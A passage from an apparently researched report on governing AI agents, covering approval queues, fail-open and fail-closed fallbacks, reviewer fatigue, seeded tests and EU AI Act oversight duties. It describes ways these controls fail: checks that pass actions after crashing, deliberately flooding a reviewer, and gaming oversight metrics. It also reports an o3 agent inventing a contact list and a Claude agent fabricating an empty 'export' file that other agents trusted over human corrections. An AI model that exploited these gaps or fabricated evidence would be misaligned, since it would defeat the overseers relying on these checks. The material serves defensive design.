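Whether to fail closed (hold requests) or fail open (let them through) depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action. Suppose the governor is down for an hour, 200 requests arrive, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Holding a request costs £5 in lost time, so failing closed costs £1,000. If a dangerous action does permanent damage worth £20,000, failing open costs £4,000 on average. If someone can repair the damage for £500, failing open costs only £100 on average. The operator should hold irreversible actions and can usually let reversible ones proceed, recording them for later review.

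The calculation assumes that dangerous requests are no more common during outages than at other times. That may be wrong if the same problem causes both, for example when a malfunctioning agent makes dangerous requests and sends so many that it overloads the governor. An operator who can't rule this out should hold more requests.

Instead of one setting for everything, the operator can define a degraded mode in advance:

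| Action | While the governor is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Read project files | Proceed |
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Proceed and review later |
| Delete branches from the shared server | Hold |
| Send customer data outside the company | Hold |
| Stop a program that is charging customers twice | Use the logged emergency route |

The last row relies on the emergency access described earlier, because holding an action can also do harm.

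In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks some of the agent's actions before they run. If it is unavailable, those actions don't run. Reading and ordinary edits to project files continue because they never need the classifier. Anthropic advises users to carry on with read-only tasks until it returns. When Anthropic's server does the checking, the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

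When a governor fails closed, a minor fault can stop everything. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made auto mode deny every action that needed checking until someone refreshed the token. Current versions refresh it and try once more. If such faults are frequent, users are likely to turn the governor off.

Software can also fail open without anyone having chosen it. An operator can add custom checks to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a check blocks an action by ending with error code 2, and any other error code lets the action proceed. A check that crashes with an ordinary error therefore blocks nothing, while the agent keeps working normally. Newer versions let the operator choose to block the action instead. The only sure way to know which setting is in force is to crash the check on purpose and see whether the action is blocked.

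An outage also leaves a backlog. Suppose a reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour is unavailable for two hours. If 15 requests arrive each hour, 30 are waiting when the reviewer returns. The reviewer can clear only five of these an hour while keeping up with new requests, so the backlog lasts about six hours. If 19 arrive each hour, 38 are waiting and clearing them takes about 38 hours. A reviewer who was nearly overloaded before the outage will therefore be under pressure for more than a day to approve requests quickly.

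### Why silence must not count as consent

Some approval systems treat a request as granted if nobody objects in time. This is dangerous for agents' actions, because the number of unread approvals rises with the load. Suppose the reviewer who clears 20 requests an hour works under a rule that any request goes ahead after waiting 30 minutes. Under the same assumptions as before, about 2 per cent of requests would go ahead unread at 15 arrivals an hour, 6 per cent at 19 and 13 per cent at 22. The queue would still look healthy, since no request could wait longer than 30 minutes.

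A timeout isn't a denial either, because nobody has judged the action unsafe. OpenAI's Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. After a denial, the agent should look for a safer method, but after a timeout it may reasonably retry the same request later. The log should also record the two separately, or an outage will look like a sudden rise in dangerous requests.

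### When auto mode hands over to a person

Auto mode has a second fallback for when the classifier works but keeps blocking actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user to approve actions. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action.

Anthropic designed the rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Each attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. In Anthropic's March test, its miss rate was 17 per cent. At that rate, if misses were independent, the chance of at least one of five attempts getting through would be 61 per cent. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but it still rises with each attempt.

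The rule's fallback may be a worse check than the classifier. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved most of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked, and they did worse later in a session, which is also when the count is most likely to have reached twenty blocks. If users are no more careful with a fallback prompt, they will approve most of the dangerous actions the classifier has just stopped.

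Whether the handover helps depends on why the classifier kept blocking. The two limits probably catch different situations. If the classifier's errors were independent, its false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would give it about a one in 16 million chance of blocking any three harmless actions in a row. Three consecutive blocks therefore almost always have a common cause. Either the agent is persisting with something dangerous, or the classifier is repeatedly misclassifying the same harmless thing, such as a storage server it has no record of the company owning. Anthropic says the usual cause is missing information about the user's systems. The handover helps in those cases because a person can supply that information.

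Twenty blocks in a session may mean very little. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty blocks, and an agent left running for days could take that many actions. A limit on the share of recent actions blocked would distinguish a long session from one with a real problem. Codex has a limit of this type, and stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

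Codex's response is also safer than a prompt, because stopping the turn doesn't give the user a one-click way to approve the blocked action. The user has to come back, look at what happened and give a new instruction. When the classifier was wrong, this takes longer than approving a prompt.

As a middle option, auto mode lets a user clear many blocks by writing a message that names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. Someone who has to type the branch's name is more likely to notice that it belongs to a colleague. Requiring such a message after repeated blocks would still draw on the user's knowledge while preventing approval by a reflexive click. However, nobody has published a comparison of typed messages and fallback prompts, and a fallback prompt may get more attention than an ordinary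 one because it is rare and follows several blocks.

In March 2026, Claude Code ended a run that reached either limit if there was no user present to ask. Under the current rule, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An overnight job can therefore finish its other tasks after a false alarm, but unattended runs no longer have a limit on repeated attempts. Operators of such runs may want to restore the old behaviour with a separate program that counts denials and stops the run.

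### Sending fewer requests to review

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to stop reviewing actions that don't need it. When too many mundane actions need approval, OpenAI advises operators to fix the boundary first, for instance by giving the agent write access to one scratch folder or allowing one exact test command. If a quarter of the 19 hourly requests are like these, removing them cuts the wait from 57 minutes to about 7. Broad permissions would shorten the queue further, but would also open a bypass channel.

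A quota limits how many requests each agent may submit. Suppose one agent sends 15 requests an hour and two others send two each. Limiting the first agent to 11 cuts the total from 19 to 15, and everyone's wait falls from 57 minutes to 9. The busy agent's remaining work still has to wait, but that work no longer delays the other two agents.

The quota should apply to the person or team responsible for the agent, because an agent that can start helpers could otherwise give each helper its own quota. Naito makes the same point about people who open extra accounts, and also expects a limit on the number of submissions to make each one larger. An agent allowed ten requests an hour may put forty deletions into one request, which doesn't reduce the review time. A quota on estimated review minutes avoids this if the operator can base the estimate on something easy to count, such as the number of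 files or recipients affected.

Slowing the agents limits the queue more directly. If each of five agents has to wait for an answer before sending another request, there can never be more than five requests in the system, whatever the agents are trying to do. In the worst case, a new request has four ahead of it and waits about 12 minutes on average. With demand at 22 requests an hour and capacity at 20, the agents would get through at least 9 per cent less work, but they can use the waiting time for tasks that need no approval.

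Retries need the same treatment, since every agent that was waiting during an outage may try again as soon as the governor returns. Claude Code waits longer after each failed connection before retrying, and it also pauses after some missing verdicts instead of retrying immediately.

Naito also proposes capping reviewers' hours, for example at 100 hours a week for a whole team, with unfinished work carried over. The cap protects the quality of each review because reviewers don't have to rush to clear the queue each week. The backlog still grows if more work arrives than the cap allows, but managers can see it growing and respond by hiring or by running fewer agents. A fall in the quality of review is much easier to miss. In Naito's simulations, combining limits on submissions with charges for complex ones postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The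 parameters were assumptions, and the advantage mostly disappeared if submitters learned to get around the charges within about six years.

### Choosing what waits

When requests still have to wait, the operator can prevent starvation by raising each request's priority the longer it waits. In the example with 12 urgent and 7 routine requests, suppose urgent requests gain priority four times as fast as routine ones. Routine requests then wait about 1 hour 44 minutes instead of 2 hours 20 minutes, and urgent ones wait about 30 minutes instead of 7 minutes. Every routine request eventually reaches the front, provided that total arrivals stay below capacity. A request that can't wait 30 minutes needs a different route.

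Reserving part of the reviewer's time for each group also prevents starvation, but fixed shares waste time because the reviewer can't use one group's quiet spells to help the other. If the reviewer splits each hour into shares that can handle 12.5 urgent and 7.5 routine requests, both groups wait nearly two hours. A better rule is to guarantee routine requests a minimum, such as every fourth review, and let urgent ones take that place when no routine request is waiting. Even if urgent requests reached 20 an hour, the reviewer would still get to five routine ones an hour.

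None of these rules lets the reviewer handle more requests. If 22 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle 20, at least two an hour must go unreviewed, and the operator can only choose which. An operator who lets old requests expire makes that choice openly. With a 30-minute limit, 13 per cent of requests return to the agent undecided, whereas they would have gone ahead unread if silence meant consent. The rest wait about 17 minutes on average, and the backlog stops growing.

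Expiry also removes requests that would need rechecking anyway because their facts may have changed. It works badly if the agent resubmits immediately, because the request then joins the back of the same queue and may expire repeatedly. The governor can prevent this by prioritizing resubmitted requests by their original arrival time and by telling a person when the same request has expired twice.

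## Can more oversight make a system less safe?

More oversight can let more dangerous actions through if the extra requests make reviewers worse at judging the other requests. Most repairs take time from the same reviewers, so an operator who strengthens one part of a system can weaken another.

### How one repair undoes another

Suppose 95 per cent of harmful actions reach the governor, and 90 per cent of those arrive with accurate evidence. If the governor refuses 89 per cent of the accurately described actions and approves all the falsely described ones, it stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.89, or about 76 per cent, of all harmful actions.

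The operator now closes some bypass channels, which raises coverage to 99 per cent. The added requests tire the reviewers, so the refusal rate falls to 80 per cent and the total drops to about 71 per cent. These figures are illustrative.

| Of 1,000 harmful actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the governor | 950 | 990 |
| Also arrive with accurate evidence | 855 | 891 |
| Also refused | 761 | 713 |

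Closing the channels would have helped if the refusal rate had stayed above about 85 per cent. Before closing a channel, the operator should therefore estimate how many requests the closure will add and free up enough review time elsewhere to handle them.

However, counting harmful actions can mislead when some do much more damage than others, as with the online shop's second payment provider. Suppose the newly covered actions make up 4 per cent of the harmful ones, and each does ten times as much damage as the others. The governor then stopped 56 per cent of the damage before the change and stops 71 per cent after it, so closing the channel is worthwhile even though the reviewers catch a smaller share of the harmful actions they see.

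Richer evidence also takes longer to review, which lengthens the queue. In the earlier queueing example, with 15 requests an hour and three minutes per review, the average wait was 9 minutes. If fuller evidence adds 45 seconds to each review, the wait rises to about 56 minutes. If it adds a full minute, the reviewer can't keep up.

Reviewers may not read the extra evidence. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped the agent's reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants missed small but important errors when they had a long log of the agent's steps. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that someone facing a "wall of context" under time pressure provides meaningful oversight. Adding the one fact that could change the decision is usually better than adding everything available.

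Longer waits then make more of the evidence outdated. Suppose the system collects evidence when the agent submits a request, and a relevant fact changes once every ten hours on average. About 1.5 per cent of requests reach the reviewer with outdated evidence when the average wait is 9 minutes, and about 8.5 per cent do when it is 56 minutes. If each of that 8.5 per cent needs a second review, the load rises from 15 to about 16.4 reviews an hour. The slower reviewer can complete only 16, so the queue grows without limit. The operator can avoid much of this by collecting the evidence when the reviewer opens the request.

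Strict blocking can fail because users switch the governor off. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier's first stage alone caught 93 per cent of overeager actions, while both stages together caught 83 per cent. But if the first stage's false alarms drove more than about 11 per cent of users to turn off all checks, it would stop fewer of these actions overall than both stages together. This assumes that users who turn the checks off run the same kinds of actions as those who keep them on.

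### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a governor that chooses how many of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set is weighted towards hard cases, such as installing a software package or running a harmless command that looks alarming.

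These labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on strict compliance. Agreement between the three roles was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model labelled 87 actions as safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role. The majority label matched Turan's own 74 per cent of the time.

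In the simulation, fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model gives the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The governor allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest, so a lower threshold means more escalation. The reviewer's reliability is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance of catching a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance then falls to 80 per cent at the 35th request, 50 per cent at the 50th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

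Turan then tried every threshold at three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A governor that escalates too little allows many dangerous actions itself, but one that escalates too much wears out the reviewer before many of those actions arrive. The safest setting is therefore somewhere in between, and at a capacity of 25 it lets through 42 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 57 per cent. Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also deliberately tire the reviewer first by sending many requests.

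The trade-off can be written as a condition. If all dangerous requests are equally serious, one more escalation helps only if:

p × r > D × δ

Here p is the chance that the extra request is dangerous, r is the share of dangerous requests the reviewer catches, D is the number of other dangerous requests in the stream, and δ is how much the extra request lowers r. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of dangerous requests, the stream contains five other dangerous requests, and each added request lowers the catch rate by 0.2 percentage points. The extra request is then worth escalating only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1.25 per cent, or one in 80.

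### What is measured and what is assumed

Turan's study had no human participants. Turan measured the risk scores that the rules and the language model gave to the 125 actions, and the agreement between the three simulated roles. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan chose its slope, its floor and the three capacities. Turan acknowledges this and notes that the main result follows directly from assuming that the reviewer tires.

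The percentages also depend on the set-up. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula gives about 52 per cent of them getting through at a capacity of 25 with full escalation. Turan's figure is higher, at 57 per cent, presumably because more of the dangerous actions come late in the test set. Of the 83 actions counted as dangerous, 52 need approval, and a careful reviewer might well allow them. However, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, which Anthropic's tester study showed is too generous to real people.

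Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from earlier work. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system to decide when to hand a case to a human expert, taking into account how much work the expert had already done. It performed better than methods that assume the expert never tires. They also used curves to represent the experts' fatigue, though they based these on psychological research.

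Yan's experiment with people found no sign that reviewing every action backfires at low volume. For a third group, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for people who reviewed all 18. Removing eight harmless prompts evidently did not make people much better at judging the rest, but the session was too short to show what happens after several hundred prompts.

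*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in software security, proposes letting agents act freely within tight limits while people audit a sample of the actions afterwards. It predicts that at high volume this will catch more errors than approving each action, but lists the claim as a hypothesis still to be tested. The claim would be wrong if reviewers caught the same share of errors as volume rose. The research on fatigue makes this unlikely, but nobody has measured the point at which another approval request starts to do more harm than good.

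### The case for reviewing everything consequential

The opposing view is that operators should review every consequential action and hire enough people to do it properly. On this view, reviewer fatigue is a staffing problem, and an airport with overworked air traffic controllers should hire more of them rather than leave some aircraft unwatched.

Turan's own figures partly support this view. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets through 39 per cent of dangerous actions, slightly less than the 42 per cent at the best setting for a capacity of 25. By the same formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 125 who sees everything would let no dangerous actions through. More oversight makes this simulated system less safe only when the operator sends the reviewer more requests without adding capacity.

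Governments take a similar position on the most serious actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises operators to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. It lists system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that call for a human checkpoint. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. According to CISA (2026), one of two US agencies involved, cyber security agencies from five countries released the guidance jointly in May.

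The argument for reviewing actions beforehand is strongest when they are irreversible. A later audit can reveal that an agent sent a customer list to the wrong company, but by then the list can't be recovered. Suppose a review costs £3 in staff time, one such action in 1,000 is harmful, the harm costs £20,000, and the reviewer would catch 60 per cent of harmful cases. Each review then prevents £12 of expected loss, so it is worth paying for even though the reviewer approves almost every action.

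Legal duties are another strong reason to keep human reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues describe the EU AI Act as requiring effective human oversight, including the ability to interpret a system's outputs, intervene and override the system. A company with such a duty can't replace its reviewers with a classifier just because the classifier makes fewer mistakes. But a long queue of hurried approvals may not meet the duty, since under the law overseers should also watch for their own tendency to trust the system too much.

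There is also some evidence that close supervision works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined web pages designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. People who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and they tended to overlook manipulative designs outside the agent's immediate path.

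An operator can't always hire enough reviewers to check every request. If agents submit 1,000 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to review, 50 reviewers would be fully busy, and the operator would need more than 50 to avoid long queues. If only 20 of those requests are for irreversible actions, two reviewers could check just those and be busy half the time.

More reviewers also don't make each review better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them. If fresh reviewers miss most dangerous commands, as they did in Anthropic's study, a larger team with the same prompts will miss most of them too.

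The number of reviewers needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. An operator who chose between them on accuracy alone could need about a third more reviews.

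The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the agencies also advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Requiring human approval for every severe, irreversible action is practical if such actions are rare. The advice becomes impractical when "consequential" comes to include most of what an agent does.

### Where to spend a minute of review

An operator can compare requests by how much lasting harm a minute of review would prevent:

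V = p × r × L / t

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, r is the chance that the reviewer would catch a harmful action, L is the irreversible loss, and t is the review time in minutes. Severity and reversibility both affect L. Uncertainty affects p. If the governor can tell that an action is harmful, it should refuse it without asking a reviewer, and if it can tell that the action is safe, it should allow it. Human review is most useful when the governor is unsure and the reviewer has the means to resolve the doubt.

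The table applies the formula to five actions. The figures are invented. For every action, r is 70 per cent and a minute of the reviewer's time costs £1.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss nobody can undo | Review time | Harm prevented per minute | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file that has a saved earlier version | 2% | £5 | 1 min | £0.07 | Allow |
| Refund £60 to a customer | 1% | £60 | 2 min | £0.21 | Allow and audit a sample |
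| Block a suspicious login for an hour | 10% | £20 | 2 min | £0.70 | Allow and audit a sample |
| Delete forty branches that have no backup | 5% | £8,000 | 10 min | £28 | Ask a person |
| Send a customer list outside the company | 3% | £50,000 | 5 min | £210 | Ask a person |

Suppose the agents propose 200 file edits, 60 refunds, 20 login blocks, two branch deletions and one transfer of a customer list in one day. Reviewing them all would take 385 minutes and prevent about £1,677 of expected loss. Reviewing only the deletions and the transfer would take 25 minutes and prevent £1,610, or 96 per cent as much. If the extra six hours lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 70 per cent to below about 67 per cent, reviewing everything would prevent less loss than reviewing only those three requests.

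These decisions don't require precise estimates. The chance of harm from deleting the branches would have to be 28 times lower before the review stopped being worth its cost. The decision on the login block is closer, because a 20 per cent chance of blocking the wrong person would raise the value of reviewing it to £1.40 a minute. Auditing a sample would show whether the true figure is that high. Even then, it may be better to block first and review afterwards, since an attacker could use the account while the request waits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends applying temporary blocks automatically, with an expiry time and later audits.

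Making an action reversible is often cheaper than reviewing it. If the shop backed up the forty branches first, the lasting loss might fall from £8,000 to £50, and the value of a review from £28 a minute to about 18 pence. The operator could then allow the deletion automatically. Some severe actions can be forbidden instead of reviewed, because the agent never has to take them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, lets an agent change test systems freely, requires approval for changes to live systems and forbids deletions on them.

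The formula needs three safeguards. The first guards against small actions that can add up. A single wrong £60 refund matters little, but an agent that issues 1,000 of them loses the shop £60,000. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore gives each agent a budget for changes and spending, and hands the work to a person after repeated denials or failed repairs.

Second, the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to which requests need the most time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Reviewers who choose how to divide their time may therefore spend too little on the hardest requests.

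Third, the categories have to be manageable. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. The operator could start with the five rows above and split a row only when audits show that it mixes safe and dangerous actions. For example, refunds to a new bank account may need their own row.

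Legal duties take priority over the formula, so the operator should set aside time for legally required reviews first. If the reviews that must happen still need more time than is available, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. All three cost money or cause delay, but none reduces the time a reviewer has to read each request, such as one to delete forty branches.

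## How can an operator tell whether a governor works?

A governor that catches almost nothing can still look good on the measures operators tend to use: few incidents, a complete log and many approved requests.

A quarter without an incident is weak evidence that a governor works. Suppose an agent proposes three seriously dangerous actions a year, at random times. The chance of a quarter without an incident is 93 per cent with a governor that stops 90 per cent of these actions, and 47 per cent with no governor. The evidence is even weaker if some harm goes undetected, as can happen with a leaked customer list. Even a complete log of the governor's decisions omits actions that bypassed it, and a careless approval leaves the same entry as a careful one. Approval rates can also be nearly the same for an excellent reviewer and an inattentive one.

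To learn more, the operator has to give the governor something it ought to stop.

### A direct test for each failure

To test coverage, the operator lists every known route to an effect and tries a harmless version of the action through each. The online shop could use the refund tool, the order database, the warehouse's old program and the second payment provider in turn to try to refund £1 to an account it owns. Each attempt has to use the agent's own machine and credentials, because an engineer's laptop may have different access. A route fails if the £1 arrives and the governor recorded no decision. The test misses unknown routes, so the shop still needs to match refunds to the governor's decisions. It should also repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool.

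Testing the governor's own software isn't enough. Tallam built the policy engine at the centre of the five-plane design, and its limits on delegated authority held in every trial. But Tallam left testing the whole system with live agents to future work, so the results don't show whether an action could get past the engine.

To test how a governor handles evidence, the operator can submit pairs of requests to delete a test branch, one for a branch that really is merged and one for a branch that an agent only guessed was merged. The governor fails if it allows both, and it isn't much use if it refuses both. The false claim should start where such claims normally do, such as in a message the agent reads, and then pass through the usual summaries and memory, since Hu found that those steps often remove warnings. Other pairs can use an outdated record, a genuine record about a different branch,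 or one report copied three times.

An operator can also put an empty file called "approvals" in shared storage and see whether the governor accepts a request that cites it. A case that Reid and colleagues describe suggests this test. In mid-2025, four AI agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Every agent that later found the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. The four spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

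A load test sends the governor more requests than usual, for example by replaying last month's busiest day at one and a half times the speed. The operator measures how long each class of request waits, the age of the oldest waiting request, and whether approvers still catch dangerous requests. In an outage test, the operator stops the governor while harmless test actions are waiting, some reversible and some not, and checks which go ahead. The operator should try several kinds of fault, because software that holds actions when the governor crashes may let them through when its answer is slow or garbled. Reid and colleagues' list of faults includes delayed responses, malformed messages and tools that contradict one another. They advise starting in an isolated environment with few agents and making the tests more realistic as trust in the controls grows.

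The direct test for approvers is the seeded test, in which the operator places a known-bad request among the real ones.

### How to run a seeded test

Airports have tested screeners with planted targets for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then reveals that the threat was fake after the screener decides. This tests only the person at the screen, so governments also send undercover testers through the whole checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that such testers had carried banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

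A seeded request must be harmless even if everyone approves it, as the planted command was in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. In a live system, the connector that holds the credentials can keep a private list of seeded requests and drop them whatever the governor decides. In case that list fails, the request should also name a target that nobody would miss, such as a branch created for the test. The system should hide the result from the agent, which might otherwise react to the refusal of something it never requested. It should also label the log entry as a test, or a later auditor may mistake it for an incident.

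An operator's own history is a good source of seeds. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses as well as inventing failures. The designer of an invented case already knows the right answer, but for a historical case, Reid and colleagues recommend first having people judge it with plenty of time and resources, then comparing their verdict with what approvers decide under their normal workload.

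Approvers soon recognise seeds that arrive at the same hour, come from an unfamiliar agent or mention a customer who isn't in the database. Seeds should arrive at random times and have the same layout as real requests, and any record a careful approver might look up has to exist. Approvers also talk to each other, so the operator should retire a seed after a few people have seen it. The operator can check the disguise by mixing seeds with real requests that approvers refused and asking someone who didn't write the seeds to pick out the fakes. If that person does much better than chance, approvers can probably do the same.

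Approvers should know that tests take place, but not when. If managers punish individual misses, approvers have a reason to warn one another about planted bad requests or to refuse anything unusual. Approvers who refused everything would catch every planted bad request, so the operator should also plant harmless requests that look odd and count how many they refuse.

Suppose ten approvers each review 50 requests a day, and 1 per cent of these are seeds. The team gets five tests a day, or 100 in a month of 20 working days. At three minutes each, reviewing those 100 takes five hours of the team's time. Seeds add more delay when approvers are nearly overloaded. In the earlier queue, with 19 requests an hour and capacity for 20, adding 1 per cent more requests raises the average wait from 57 to 71 minutes.

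Planting many more seeds for a week would give quicker results, but it would make approvers look better than they are in an ordinary week. People find dangers more easily when they are common, as the radiologists in the breast-screening study did. Keeping up the higher rate all year may sustain the extra alertness, but it also means extra work all year.

### What a clean result proves

If a governor misses a share p of dangerous requests, its chance of catching n independent seeds in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

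p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 seeds, this is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of seeds gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Seeds, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the example above, the team receives 100 seeds a month but each approver receives only ten. If the team catches every seed in a month, the operator can put its miss rate below 3 per cent, but an approver who catches all ten might still miss one dangerous request in four. The operator can therefore use monthly results to judge the team but not to rank its members.

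Results with some misses are also imprecise. If the team misses 12 of 100 seeds, the 95 per cent interval for its true miss rate runs from about 7 to 20 per cent. Detecting a change takes even more seeds. The operator needs about 200 before the change and 200 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

These figures assume that the seeds resemble real dangerous requests and differ from one another. A hundred versions of the same branch deletion reveal little about how the governor handles refunds. Rare kinds of request are harder to test because a team that sees ten irreversible requests a week can't hide 100 seeds among them in a month. The operator must spread the tests over a longer period or accept a less certain answer. Operators also can't write seeds for dangers nobody has thought of, so seeded tests expose only known types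 of failure, as Reid and colleagues note.

Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, so an operator can run thousands of seeded test cases through a copy of it overnight. The main risk is that its developers have already tuned it to the same cases.

### Measures for everyday use

Between tests, an operator can monitor the queue and the reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking six measures, each of which can mislead.

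| Measure | How an operator might misread it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Short waits may mean that reviewers are rushing | Close old requests and reopen them as new |
| Approvals per hour | A high figure may reflect easy requests or unread ones | Take the easy requests first |
| Time spent per request | The prompt may be open while the reviewer is at lunch | Leave prompts open before clicking |
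| Escalation rate | A high rate may reflect caution or a lack of authority to decide | Pass on anything that takes long |
| Override rate | A low rate may mean that the agent is good or that reviewers defer to it | Refuse a few harmless requests |
| Seeded-error detection | A high rate may mean that the seeds are easy | Choose obvious seeds or warn colleagues |

The measures are more useful together. Suppose the queue gets shorter, approvals per hour double and the time spent on each request halves. Reviewers may have become faster, perhaps because the prompts have improved, if they still catch the same share of seeded errors. But if that share has fallen from 70 to 45 per cent, they have shortened the queue by reading less.

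Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Seeded tests can help find that maximum. The operator raises the workload in steps, measures detection at each one, and sets the limit below the point where detection starts to fall.

None of the six measures shows whether reviewers understood the work they approved. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, which evidence the system used and where someone could have stepped in. The operator can then compare the reviewers' accuracy with their confidence.

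### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. These requirements would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that deletes branches or issues refunds.

A governor that approves everything could still meet two logging requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers, the companies that supply the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

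The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two qualified people separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It sets no limit on how many errors those people may miss.

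As of December 2026, neither the logging duty nor the oversight duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing late technical standards as one reason. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

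No harmonised standard yet sets a measurable test of human oversight. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, but by late October the European Union had published only one for the high-risk rules, on quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, and its public comment period ended on 7 October. The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias and another on overload, so the final version may give operators a more definite test. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that two standards for logs were moving forward but neither was final.

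Without such a test, a company may rely on a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of possible items, such as whether overseers have learned about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. A company could meet both requirements while its approvers miss most dangerous requests. The paper also describes trials in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers measure how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override. Trials measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need money and expertise, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a trial where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as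 compliant, since a company can always justify its choice afterwards.

Seeded tests partly answer the objection that testing takes too much time, because they run in the ordinary queue. A team of ten can spare five hours of reviewers' time a month, although someone still has to write the seeds and interpret the results.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, argues for a stricter interpretation of the law, in which a log nobody reads is not effective oversight and an agent's operator needs a recorded decision for every consequential action. The Act doesn't prescribe this design, and the post promotes an open-source governor that produces these records. Its point about unread logs is still a reasonable reading of the word "effectively".

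### Who should run the tests

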